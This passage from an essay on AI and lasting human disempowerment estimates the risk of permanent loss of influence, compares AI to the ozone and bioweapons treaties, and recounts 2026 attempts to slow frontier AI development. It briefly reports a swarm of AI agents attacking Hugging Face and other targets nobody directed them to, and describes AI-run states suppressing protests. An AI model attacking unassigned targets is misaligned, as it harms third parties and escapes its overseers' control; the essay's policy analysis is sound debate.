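total = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

They give no estimates, but suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 20% chance that people would never recover from it. That makes a 2% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. If there is also a 3% chance that people lose their influence for good through quiet institutional change, the total is 5%, and most of it comes from futures without a catastrophe.

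Even if people had been powerless for 50 years, anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why they couldn't recover in the next 50. Lost skills are one possible reason, but people can relearn skills from books or from another country. Dependence on AI would be harder to escape. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to dependence on the power grid, which nobody could switch off now without immense harm. The most serious obstacle may be force. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a state whose AI predicts protests and stops them before they begin. Its citizens might have no way to change anything, even if they knew exactly what they wanted to change.

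The definition doesn't specify which people should have the influence. If 100 people controlled all the world's AI, humans would still be shaping the future, but almost everyone would have lost their influence over it.

### Refusals that worked, and one that didn't

Humanity has sometimes refused a useful technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including those in fridges and spray cans. Industry had substitutes, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the gases in the air. When emissions of one banned gas rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

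The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. The United States had renounced these weapons on its own in 1969, and kept to this while the Soviet Union cheated. It was not conquered as a result, partly because it had nuclear weapons. Holding back alone is therefore not always as dangerous as it is in the table of two countries.

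AI would be harder to refuse than either. It has no close substitute, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. It would be harder still to detect whether a foreign ministry had started letting AI make its decisions.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

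*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, because those tools didn't exist. It didn't ask anyone to slow down.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing model improvement. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among democratic countries, and then seeking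 agreement with authoritarian ones.

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An escape from a prisoner's dilemma would start like this, with rivals saying publicly that they would hold back if the others did. But an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce can break competition law. By November, lawyers were advising laboratories on how to reduce that risk, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Amodei had said that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

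The government refused the slowdown. Two days after the essay, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his position to rivalry with China and describes Congress as divided. Earlier in the year, the administration had also opposed a milder measure, a Utah Republican's bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

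At the end of September, Trump signed what he called a morally binding agreement with AI companies on internal controls and outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), in Czech, reports that the companies have promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump still says that nobody can slow AI down.

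Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his argument that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), in Japanese, adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and other work and is moving more than 100 others.

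Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a record-breaking model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would directly limit the delegation that the 26% figure measures.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see the training begin, and that the company kept releasing new products throughout the autumn. The post still argues that the delay was real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in a document for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

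Others think the plan is far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how much time safety requires. The lead that ChinaTalk describes might almost be enough if safety takes one year, but if it takes ten, countries would have to slow down together.

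People could support these proposals without opposing replacement. Amodei wants companies to build very powerful AI, but more carefully, and slower development could still end with AI running most things. The proposals do test whether people could coordinate to refuse replacement if they wanted to. So far, competitors have agreed in public and one company has accepted a modest sacrifice, but no law requires any of them to slow down.

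In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but that it is still unclear what Congress will do about AI. The poll doesn't show what those voters wanted, and some may have been thinking mainly of a data centre near their home.

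A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes much closer to refusing succession. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If both chambers passed it and Trump vetoed it, they would need a two-thirds vote in each to override him. Even with every vote on the Democratic side, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.
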